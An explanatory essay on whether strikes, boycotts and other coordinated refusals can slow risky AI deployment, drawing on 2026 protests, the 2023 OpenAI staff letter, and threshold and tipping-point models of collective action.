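# Can Coordinated Refusal by Workers, Firms or Users Slow Risky AI Deployment?

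## What coordinated refusal is and what would count as slowing AI

Coordinated refusal happens when several people or organisations withhold their work, goods, money or participation, each partly because the others do. Strikes and boycotts are familiar examples. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and people worried about AI have since tried the method on other companies that build and sell it. They usually want to stop or slow a risky deployment, which here means the use of an AI system in a way that they think could cause serious harm.

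Refusers can withhold four things. Employees can withhold labour by declining to work on a system or leaving. Firms can withhold supply, as when a chip maker, cloud company or owner of useful data declines to sell. Customers can withhold custom, meaning their use of a product as well as their payments, since even free users may be valuable to the company. A profession can withhold participation if its governing body forbids members to work with a system. A medical body could do this, for example, and doctors who were willing to take part may then have to stay out too.

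A refusal is coordinated only if each person refuses partly because the others do. Ten programmers who leave a company in the same month for better pay elsewhere have not coordinated. A person who cancels a subscription after hearing that friends have cancelled theirs is taking part in a coordinated refusal, even if nobody signed an agreement. The number of friends it took is that person's threshold.

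### Petitions, warnings, resignations and laws

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Both the resignation and the accusation resemble coordinated refusal. The resignation withheld labour, but only one person's, and Coxon did not make it depend on what anyone else did. If colleagues had left because Coxon left, it would have been the first step of a coordinated refusal. The accusation was closer to whistleblowing, in which an insider passes on information but may keep doing the job for years.

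Two days after Coxon's warning, a member of the public started a petition to Congress, Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which gathered 1,577 signatures. Its author also mentioned an open letter in which nearly 1,400 AI employees urged the US government to pace the development of automated AI. Their companies badly need these employees' labor, but signing a letter does not withhold it, since signers can keep training models.

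Regulation also differs from refusal because it binds people who disagree. A second petition, Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As the petitioners describe it, the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, even at companies that see no danger. Refusers cannot force those companies to stop and can only withhold what they themselves provide.

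### The Freeze AI walkout

On 20 October 2026 activists across the United States held a national walkout called by the nonprofit Irreplaceable, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". A walkout is by name a refusal, so it is a fair test of the definition. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour union leaders launched Irreplaceable that August to win federal legislation on AI. Its partners for the day included the consumer group Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United. The protesters demanded a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for how companies build AI and how people use it. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), published before the walkout, reported that protesters in Boston also wanted the public to have a greater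 say in such decisions.

There is no reliable national figure for turnout. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026) also reported dozens at the Boston rally. If those three places were typical, the total would be in the low thousands, but nobody has shown that they were.

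The people who joined the walkout mostly withheld an afternoon's class attendance from their universities. Of the 22 sites on an early list in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, 19 were universities or colleges. Universities do not sell advanced AI models, and they lose very little when a student misses a lecture. Some professors planned to join in Boston and had labour to withhold, but they too would have withheld it from their universities. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI lost no engineers, suppliers or paying customers that day.

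The organisers' strategy did not depend on such losses either. Adame (2026), in *‘It’s a black box’*, described the walkout as part of an effort to raise awareness. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes recruiting supporters in 2026, assembling a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates during the 2028 elections and having binding regulations in force by 1 January 2030. Irreplaceable chose as its precedent the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, which it says brought a million people to Central Park in New York. Those marchers were trying to influence governments, not refusing to build weapons. The October walkout was coordinated, but it was a protest directed at Congress, so its success would be evidence that crowds can influence legislators and hardly any evidence about refusal.

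In an ordinary strike, by contrast, the employer who loses the labour can also grant the demand. Such strikes are common. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* cites a Cornell University count of 298 in the United States that year. The government counted 30 stoppages because it leaves out small and short ones. Strikes against a whole political situation are rarer. Bill Gould, an emeritus professor of law at Stanford, said in KQED's *Thousands Gather in San Francisco, Businesses Close* (2026) that Americans seldom organise general strikes because they are so hard to coordinate. He drew a comparison with 1934, when 150,000 workers in San Francisco stopped work for four days after police fired into a crowd of pickets and killed three.

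### Slower than what?

Slowing a deployment means making it happen later than it otherwise would, cover less, or include safeguards it would have lacked. Suppose a hospital chain plans to let an AI system decide, starting in March, which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and its nurses refuse to work with the system. The chain might delay the start until September, limit the system to sorting minor injuries, or start in March but give nurses the right to overrule it. All three count as slowing, although including the last two is perhaps a little generous, because the start date need not change.

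Campaigns differ over which of these they want. The Freeze AI protesters wanted a later date, while the campaign group Pause AI objected to a missing safeguard when it protested against Google DeepMind over the release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to the forum post *overview of recent international demonstrations against ai*, the complaint was that the company had not kept its earlier commitments on how it would assess the risks of new models.

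Delay is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without the refusal. If the hospital's software was never going to be ready before September, the nurses delayed nothing, even if the chain announces a postponement. If the chain launches on schedule in March but had been about to move the date up to January, the nurses delayed it by two months and may never know. The best evidence is a plan that the company wrote down before the refusal began. Without one, researchers can look at a similar company that met no refusal, though the two may differ in other ways that affect timing.

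Slowing one company is also much easier than slowing the whole field. Suppose there are two frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models. Without any refusal, lab A would release a system of a certain ability in month 10, and its nearest rival, lab B, would release an equal one in month 14. If a refusal delays A by six months, A releases its system in month 16, but B still releases one in month 14, so the field is delayed by only four months. The same refusal at B would not delay the field at all. In general, if a refusal delays the leader by *d* months and the leader was *g* months ahead, the first release of such a system is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*.

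This simple calculation assumes that B's pace stays the same. B might speed up because some of A's engineers and customers move to it, or slow down because the rival it was chasing has slowed. Either way, the two kinds of slowing matter to different refusers. An engineer who objects to an employer's conduct may be satisfied with delaying that employer, but someone who fears what the system could do in anyone's hands has gained only the four months.

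In March 2026, dozens of people from a group called Stop the AI Race went to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Michael Trazzi, a member of the group, thought a pause would become enforceable "once we have everyone agreeing". Such a commitment might slow the whole field, whereas a halt at one lab would mostly slow that lab.

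### Whose risk, and at whose expense

The people who walked out in October disagreed about what the danger was. Ryan Dolinsky, a student at Purchase, told News 12 of a fear that AI would take over coding and other entry-level jobs. Another Purchase student, Zoe Marks, thought that people were losing the ability to write. Protesters outside OpenAI's office carried signs about data centres' water use. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These worries call for different remedies, since a longer safety test would do nothing for Dolinsky's job prospects and waiting a year to give coding work to AI would do little to reduce the risk Hubinger described.

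Critics of the industry also disagree about whether to believe its warnings. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a pause in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded in Common Dreams with *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The headline shows that the group distrusted the executives but thought the danger was real.

Delaying an AI system that frightens some people may harm others whom it would have helped. Even leading critics grant that AI can have benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on building data centres, said that AI and robotics have "some positive things" (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Irreplaceable also hopes for AI that "speeds up science".

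Coordinated refusal can harm people whom an AI system would have helped. Diabetes can damage the retina and in time cause blindness, so patients need regular eye examinations. Suppose a diabetes clinic plans to install an AI system that reads photographs of the retina on the spot, which would let it examine 100 patients a year who would otherwise go without. If a refusal keeps the system out for six months, about 50 patients will go unexamined, and some of them may lose sight that early treatment would have saved.

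How heavily this weighs against refusal depends on what the refusers delay. A freeze on the largest general-purpose models would not affect a retinal camera, but a literal freeze on "AI development" would stop work on a better one. Refusers who want a narrower use or an added safeguard can sometimes avoid the worst of this loss, which is one reason to count those outcomes as successes in their own right.

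### Why people leave refusing to others

Suppose a group of engineers agree that an AI system is dangerous and that delaying it is worth the sacrifice. If enough of them refuse to work on it, everyone who feared the system benefits from the delay, including the engineers who kept working for pay. Each engineer therefore does best by letting the others refuse. This is free-riding, and if everyone does it, nobody refuses and they are all worse off than if they all had. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Hila (2026) gives a short account of it in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*.

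An engineer who wants a delay has a strong incentive to let others do the refusing. If engineers consider only personal gain, each will refuse only when the value of the delay to them, multiplied by the chance that their refusal decides the outcome, exceeds what refusing would cost them. If the delay is worth $100,000 to an engineer and that chance is one in a thousand, refusing is worth at most $100, far less than losing a job would cost. Microsoft employees who joined the protests of No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against the company's sales to Israel, were "more or less signing up to get fired", according to the *overview of recent international demonstrations against ai*. Had they won, colleagues who shared their objection but kept quiet would have benefited equally without risking their jobs.

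Olson concluded that small groups act together more easily than large ones, and that large ones need some form of compulsion. In a team of ten, each person's refusal has a large effect, and the others notice who hasn't joined. Each of a million subscribers gives up little by cancelling, but a single cancellation is barely noticeable.

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that people often cooperate where Olson's reasoning predicts they will not. Hila explains that people who deal with one another repeatedly and can talk come to favour those who return cooperation over those who only take. Colleagues in one office meet these conditions, unlike strangers who use the same chatbot. An engineer who cannot in good conscience build a weapon will also refuse, even when *p* is zero, though a person who would refuse whatever the others did is, strictly speaking,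 not coordinating with them.

Getting people to join is in any case only part of the task. For a refusal to slow a deployment by its own force, without the help of a law, four conditions have to hold:

1. Enough people refuse. How many is enough depends on what they withhold and on how many others each of them waits for.
2. The refusal lasts. A company can sit out a stoppage of one afternoon, and most companies can sit out a week.
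3. The target feels the cost. The loss has to fall on the organisation that decides about the deployment, and it has to be large beside what that organisation expects to earn from going ahead.
4. Nobody else supplies what the refusers withhold, or at least nobody does so quickly.

Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. If a company needs four months to replace the people who left, their refusal may delay deployment by up to four months. But strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. A thousand engineers can refuse to work for a year without delaying anything if a contractor can take over right away, while three people might hold up a launch for months if only they understand a necessary component.

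## How one person's refusal depends on how many others refuse

An engineer who would never be the first to refuse a project may be willing to be the fiftieth. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His model covers any choice between two actions whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. His usual example was joining a riot, but he also meant the model to apply to strikes, and it fits a refusal to build an AI system equally well.

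Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called instigators, act even if nobody else does. Someone who would never act has a threshold of 100%.

### One hundred engineers

Suppose 100 engineers at an AI company are deciding whether to sign a public refusal to work on a weapons system. The first would sign alone, the second would sign after one other person, the third after two others, and so on up to an engineer who would sign only after the other 99. The first engineer signs, which is enough for the second. Their two signatures are enough for the third, and the cascade continues until all 100 have signed.

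If one engineer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still signs, but nobody will sign second. Two engineers are each waiting for two signatures, and there is only one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Granovetter used the same numbers for a crowd in a square. He imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the only difference is that one person in the second crowd is slightly more hesitant. Journalists could easily make the same mistake about the engineers. A single signature on a refusal is poor evidence that the other 99 approve of the weapon.

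A group can fail to act even when all its members are eager to. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group whose members would each act as soon as one other person did. They are far more eager than the engineers, whose average threshold is almost 50, but none of them ever acts because nobody is willing to go first. A refusal can reach all *N* members of a group only if, for every *L* from zero to *N* − 1, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or lower.

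Chance alone can therefore make similar companies behave differently. Suppose that thresholds across the profession are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and that each company hires 100 engineers from it at random. By Granovetter's calculation, 37% of the companies would have no instigator, and another 14% would have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. At most one engineer would refuse in just over half of the companies.

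### Where a refusal stops

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has refused by step *t*. At the next step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than *r*(*t*) refuses, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

For example, if 60% of the engineers have refused by step 2, the share refusing at step 3 is the share with thresholds of 60% or lower. The process stops at an equilibrium, a level *r* at which *F*(*r*) = *r*. On a graph, this is where the curve *F* meets the 45-degree diagonal. A refusal that starts from zero stops at the first point where the curve crosses the diagonal from above.

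Whether an equilibrium lasts depends on the slope of *F* there, which measures how many people have thresholds close to that level. Suppose that 1,000 engineers have settled at 300 signatures, that signers can withdraw their names, and that ten more people then sign on impulse. If the slope is 0.5, only 305 people are willing to sign when the total is 310, so the total falls to 305 and then drifts back to 300. If the slope is 2, 320 people are willing to sign, so the total rises to 320, then to 340, and keeps growing. In general, each step multiplies a small departure from equilibrium by the slope, so the departure dies out if the slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

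An equilibrium with a slope above 1 is a tipping point, and researchers have run experiments to find where tipping points lie in real groups. Near one, a small change in either direction grows. If ten of the 300 signers withdraw, 20 fewer people are willing to sign at the next step, and then 40 fewer. Similarly, the last companies holding out against a new technology may give in one after another.

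Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it in the early 1970s to study racial segregation. In Schelling's models, each household moves out once too many of its neighbours belong to another group, and one group can leave a neighbourhood entirely even though its members would have tolerated some mixing. Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) extended this "critical mass" reasoning to bank runs, jaywalking and applause. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Schelling was mainly interested in how one group can have several equilibria, while Granovetter asked which one it reaches if nobody has acted at the start.

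The engineers at a large company might have one stable equilibrium at five refusers and another at 900. If they start from zero and decide by watching how many others refuse, they will stop at five. They would stay at 900 if they could get there, so a pledge that takes effect only after a set number have signed is attractive.

### Why the spread of thresholds matters

An even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is convenient but unlikely. Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, a bell curve in which most people's thresholds are near the average and few are far from it. He again used a group of 100, kept the average threshold at 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the average.

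As the standard deviation rose, the final number of participants at first increased slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Solving the equation gives about four participants at a standard deviation of 12 and practically everyone at 13.

A wider spread of thresholds means more people who are eager to refuse and more who are reluctant. The extra reluctant people make no difference early on, because they would have joined late anyway, but the extra eager ones get the refusal through its first few steps. Below the critical spread, *F* crosses the diagonal at a low level, and the refusal stops growing there. At the critical spread, *F* just touches the diagonal, with a slope of exactly 1. Beyond it, *F* stays above the diagonal until participation is almost complete. If the spread keeps growing, the final number slowly falls again towards 50, because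 more and more people have thresholds too high for any turnout to meet.

Engineers who are all mildly worried may therefore never refuse, while nearly all may refuse at a company where the average worry is the same but varies more from person to person. Resignations can also weaken a later refusal. A researcher who leaves over safety, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, probably had a low threshold, so the remaining colleagues lose someone who might have refused first. The resignation could still help if they treat it as an example to follow.

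All of this assumes that people keep exactly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability. If a person's threshold is *T*% of the group and *L*% have already acted, that person acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, the value in most of the simulations, an engineer with a threshold of 30% has an even chance of signing when 30% have signed, a 12% chance when 20% have, and about one chance in 400 when nobody has. People who have signed may also change their minds.

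Random variation in people's behaviour made the outcome easier to predict in simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread of thresholds. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed, but with added randomness, practically all of them reached full participation within 25 steps. Eventually somebody acts a little early and closes the gap at which the group was stuck. Others sometimes drop out, but they are soon replaced if most people are fairly willing to take part. Random early action can even start a refusal in a group that has no instigator.

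The effect depends on group size. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten steps, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. The example of the single changed threshold therefore probably exaggerates how much depends on one engineer in a large company, though not in a small team. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organisers of a small group must make sure that the instigators turn up, while organisers of a large one should raise general interest and be patient. But patience may not suit people who want to stop a deployment. The model's steps have no fixed length, and if each takes a week, an employer has about ten weeks to dismiss the early signers or launch the product.

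### What sets a person's threshold

A person's threshold is the number of others who must refuse before the benefits of refusing exceed the costs for that person. Suppose that a company will dismiss ten randomly chosen signers of a refusal, however many people sign. One engineer would lose $200,000 if dismissed and values a clear conscience at $20,000. If 100 others sign, the engineer's chance of dismissal is 10 in 101 and the expected loss is just under $20,000, so the engineer's threshold is 100.

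An outside job offer that cut the loss from dismissal to $50,000 would lower the threshold to 25. Stronger conviction would also lower it. An engineer without the offer who valued a clear conscience at $40,000 would have a threshold of 50. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike than teachers with tenure would.

The engineer in this example gets a clear conscience only by signing, but someone who mainly wants a delay can free-ride on other people's signatures. Such an engineer might sign as one of 50, when each name seems to count, but see no need to sign as one of 500. This can violate an assumption of Granovetter's equation, that once enough people have joined to make joining worthwhile, it stays worthwhile as more join. Participation may then rise and fall without ever settling.

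People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter gave the example of a person with a threshold of 50% in a group of 100, of whom 48 have acted. If everyone counted equally, the person would not join. But if 20 of the group are friends, 15 of those friends have acted, and each friend counts as two strangers, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

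Friendships can stop a cascade as well as help it. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone would join if friendships had no effect. When Granovetter's team added friendships to a simulation of this group, the most common result was that only one person joined, because the person next in line often has few ties to those who have already acted.

### Objections that nobody can see

Beliefs about colleagues are often wrong because people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means stating in public a preference that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution,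 had privately doubted that it would succeed.

Kuran assumed that people weigh their reputation against their integrity when they take a public position. Siding with the government or the opposition improves their reputation more when that side has more supporters, and they lose more integrity the further their public position is from their private view. In his model, nobody expects to change the outcome alone. The people most strongly opposed to the government therefore have the lowest thresholds, meaning they need the fewest others to oppose it publicly before they join, but even they may stay silent if they expect to be alone.

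Private opposition can then grow for years without anyone noticing. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population is completely opposed to the government in private, yet nobody opposes it openly. If people came to expect that slightly more than 15% would oppose it openly, everyone would eventually do so.

The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose 60 of the 100 engineers privately object to the weapons system, and each would sign after 20 others had. Nobody signs, and each of the 60 may take the lack of signatures as proof that the others are content. In Granovetter's model nobody would ever sign, because people respond only to what others have already done. In Kuran's model people respond to what they expect others to do, so an anonymous poll could start the refusal if it persuaded each objector that at least 20 others would sign.

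### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Sam Altman returned as chief executive. The board had dismissed him on Friday 17 November. The employees were not trying to slow AI, but their letter is useful here because it was a conditional threat to withhold labour at a frontier lab, and journalists counted the signatures as they came in.

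Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced just before midnight on Sunday that the company had hired Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman to run a new AI lab (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft also promised to take any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The letter began circulating on Monday (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

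Data Center Dynamics first reported 505 signatures that day and later updated the figure to 721. By the end of the day, according to The Irish Times, 747 of 770 employees had signed, a rise from 66% to 97% of the staff in less than a day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, so the signers never had to carry out their threat.

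The rise looks like a cascade. Anyone who signed on Monday afternoon could have read that most of the company had already signed. But the published counts begin at around 500, so they leave out the earliest signers, who would have been most exposed. The employees may also have been reacting independently to the same news. Granovetter discusses a similar case, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and how many other names that person had seen.

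Microsoft's promise should have lowered thresholds, for the same reason as the job offer in the earlier calculation. The signers evidently thought it mattered, since they wrote in the letter that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. Its effect can't be measured, because it came before the letter and there is no earlier count to compare. The offer may also have been less attractive than it looked, since Wccftech reported that it was only verbal and that, according to one employee, nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. Employees also had other options, as Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers.

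Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were planning to buy their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the deal was at risk if Altman did not return. One employee, quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Engineers who refuse to build a profitable AI system have the opposite incentive, because a successful refusal may reduce the value of their own shares.

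Signing was also a much smaller step than leaving. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned, according to City A.M.'s *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. A former employee later described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", DailyAI reported. So the 747 signatures are an upper limit on how many people were ready to leave, and the real number may have been far lower.

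Wccftech reported that some employees felt pressure to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once more than 700 of 770 people have signed, the few missing names are easy to notice. Kuran's theory, which explains why objectors stay silent while a refusal is small, also implies that people who privately disagree with a popular refusal may sign it anyway. Support for Altman was probably strong, but the 97% figure likely overstates it.

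### Organisations, employers and measurement

Writing about explanations of the Arab Spring, Tom Slee argues in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that cascade models focus too much on individuals and neglect organisations, shared identity and the difficulty of establishing trust. The OpenAI letter supports this objection. Its early signers included the chief technology officer, the chief operating officer and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had helped to remove Altman (Reuters, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns*, 2023). OpenAI's investors were also pressing for Altman's return.

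Granovetter's basic equation gives the chief technology officer the same weight as anyone else. Kuran's version partly corrects this by giving influential people more weight, but junior staff can also infer from an executive's signature that signing is unlikely to get them into trouble with their managers. Engineers who refuse work that their managers want done have no such reassurance. They may need a union or an organising committee to provide it, and the equation includes neither.

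Slee also doubts that large protests are safer than small ones, which is an assumption in both Kuran's model and the example of the company that always dismisses ten people. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered. A government can ignore a handful of protesters but may feel forced to crush a large crowd, and an employer might tolerate five refusers but dismiss 50. A large group would protect engineers at such a company only if it were too large to replace. Engineers there could still have thresholds, since people may join a large refusal simply because it is more likely to make a difference.

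Preference falsification is especially hard to use for prediction. Slee points out that before an uprising, people who hide their discontent look exactly like people who are content, so observers can tell them apart only afterwards. A secret ballot would help at a company, provided employees believed it was secret.

Granovetter admitted that thresholds are nearly as hard to observe in advance. One remedy is to infer a group's thresholds from the order in which its members acted, relate them to facts such as age and education, and use the results to predict what another group will do. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five.

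When the background facts explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When the facts explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many were almost perfect. Granovetter was cautious about this success because researchers could not have collected some of the facts before the women made their decisions.

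Repeating the exercise at AI companies would require dated signatures from several refusals, and even those might mislead. A person's threshold is specific to a situation because it depends on what they stand to gain and lose in it. An OpenAI engineer who signed in support of Altman after 400 colleagues had done so might refuse to work on a weapons contract even if no one else did, or might never refuse.

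## How large a minority has to be before a group tips

Nobody can observe a workforce's thresholds in advance, so organisers would like to know roughly what share of a group has to refuse before the rest will join. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, list earlier estimates ranging from 10% of the group, in simulations of how a new word spreads, to 30% or 40%, in studies of gender conventions. In their own experiment, the figure was near 25%. The estimates differ partly because people in some groups see more of their fellow members than people in others do.

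### Too few contacts, or too many

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone sees everyone else. In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts instead placed people on a random network, where each person watches only their own contacts and acts once a certain share of them have acted. In this model, a single person can set off a large cascade only within a limited range of connectivity. As Harris and Topaz (2026) explain in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, a network below that range is too sparse to pass the behaviour on. Above it, people have so many contacts that one person's action cannot push any of them over their threshold.

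Suppose every engineer will refuse once a fifth of their contacts have refused. A lone refuser can then persuade only people with five contacts or fewer. Each of those people joins and exposes all their other contacts to the refusal. If contacts form at random and people have *z* of them on average, each exposed person goes on to expose, on average,

*R* = *z* × Pr(*k* ≤ 3)

others, where *k* is the number of contacts of a randomly chosen person. The refusal can grow if *R* is above 1. With an average of four contacts *R* is about 1.7, but with eight it is only 0.34, because hardly anyone is still persuadable by a single colleague. The range runs from about 1 contact to about 5.8.

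Real workplaces are not random networks, and a refusal that starts with 20 people can spread where one person's would not. Still, the upper limit is easy to overlook. A company-wide message board lets everyone read about a refusal, but it also shows them that thousands of colleagues have not joined. Employers tend to worry instead that message boards will help a refusal spread, and some, including Google, have restricted internal communication.

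### Behaviour that needs several contacts

Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that some behaviours can spread through a single contact, while others, called complex contagions, need reinforcement from several people. News and measles are simple contagions because one contact is enough. The difference matters most for long ties, the links between people in distant parts of a network. A friend in another office can bring news that would otherwise take weeks to arrive, but can't alone provide the reinforcement that a complex contagion needs.

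In 2010, Centola tested how network structure affects adoption by arranging members of an online health forum into different networks and tracking who signed up for a new service. About 54% signed up in clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also connected to one another, compared with about 38% in random networks, which had more ties between distant parts of the network.

Refusal at work is usually a complex contagion, meaning that people tend to join only after several others have. An engineer who refuses can lose a salary or a visa, and one fellow refuser offers little protection against dismissal. One refuser is also unlikely to delay anything, so joining looks futile until there are more. And three colleagues who refuse independently are better evidence that something is wrong with the project than one, who may have a private grievance or an unusual conscience. But people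 give up so little by cancelling a chatbot subscription that one friend's post may be enough to persuade them.

Which teams the first refusers are on can therefore matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a company has ten refusers, and each of its other engineers will join only after seeing two refusals on their own team. If the ten are spread across ten teams, nobody else joins, but if five are on one team and five on another, everyone else on those two teams has reason to join.

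### The 25% experiment

Centola and Becker's team recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both partners saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Members saw only their own partners' answers and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

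The researchers then had confederates in each group start using a different name and stick to it whatever happened. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and by the last round only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%. Between 72% and 100% of the other members switched where the confederates were 25% to 27% of the group, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, the new name failed in one and caught on in the other, which had one more confederate.

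Centola, Becker and colleagues derive the jump from a simple model in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Each member uses whichever name came up most often in their last 12 meetings. If a quarter of the group always say "Mary", an ordinary member hears "Mary" in about three meetings out of 12, and the chance of hearing it in seven or more is only 1.4%. But the few who do hear it that often start saying it too, so everyone else hears it slightly more. This feedback continues until everyone has switched if those who always say "Mary" make up more than about 24% of the group, and soon dies away if they make up less.

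The game differs from a refusal in ways that make 25% a poor target for a staff letter. Members had no reason to prefer one name to another, and only 10 cents was at stake in each meeting. They also lost money whenever they failed to match a confederate, while an engineer who keeps working beside refusers usually loses nothing. Above all, the confederates never gave in. If a quarter of a company's engineers sign a letter but half of them would withdraw if threatened with dismissal, the committed minority is an eighth of the engineers. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

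*Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* reports that, in a simulation, tipping a population takes only about half as many people who always oppose the status quo as people who merely ignore social pressure. But habitual opponents would be unreliable allies in a long refusal, because they would turn against it once it became the norm.

### Groups that stay stuck

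A group can also keep a norm that nearly all its members want to abandon. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler produced this result with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of 20 people (*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, 2020; final version 2021). In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then the rewards changed for one member after another until nearly everyone would have earned more from green, and all members knew this was happening. When a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the one with the rarer colour paid more.

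Let *q* be the share choosing green, *b* the extra reward for choosing it and *p* the largest possible penalty. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected cost is *p*(1 − *q*)². For someone who chooses blue it is *pq*². Green becomes the better choice when *b* is larger than the difference between the two, which happens once

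*q* > ½(1 − *b*/*p*).

The tipping point is 30% if the reward is 40% of the penalty, and 43% if the reward is 14% of the penalty.

All six groups with a tipping point of 30% switched to green, as did five of the six with a tipping point of 23%. None of the six at 43% did. The share choosing green in those groups never rose above 20%, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, although almost everyone wanted green by the end. In the researchers' simulations, groups nearly always changed if the tipping point was below 35% and rarely if it was much higher. This 35% is the highest tipping point that a group is likely to reach when its members have to decide for themselves whether to go first, whereas Centola's 25% is the size of a committed minority.

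Some groups set their own penalties and could have made them so low that choosing green cost almost nothing. Instead, they set them high enough that the tipping point averaged 40%, and five of the six groups stayed with blue. Even members who wanted green raised the penalties, apparently to avoid losses during a messy transition, and especially after a large loss of their own. Similarly, engineers who share the refusers' objection may still resent them for a missed deadline.

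Andreoni and colleagues then tried to help groups with a 43% tipping point to change. A poll of members' preferences worked in five of six groups, and public information about what most people wanted worked in four of six. (VoxEU's account of the published version gives a combined total of ten successes in 12 groups, rather than nine.) Rewarding the people who went first produced more attempts, but only three of six groups changed. Showing everyone's choices instantly helped only one of six groups and discouraged attempts in the others, because would-be leaders quickly saw that hardly anyone had followed.

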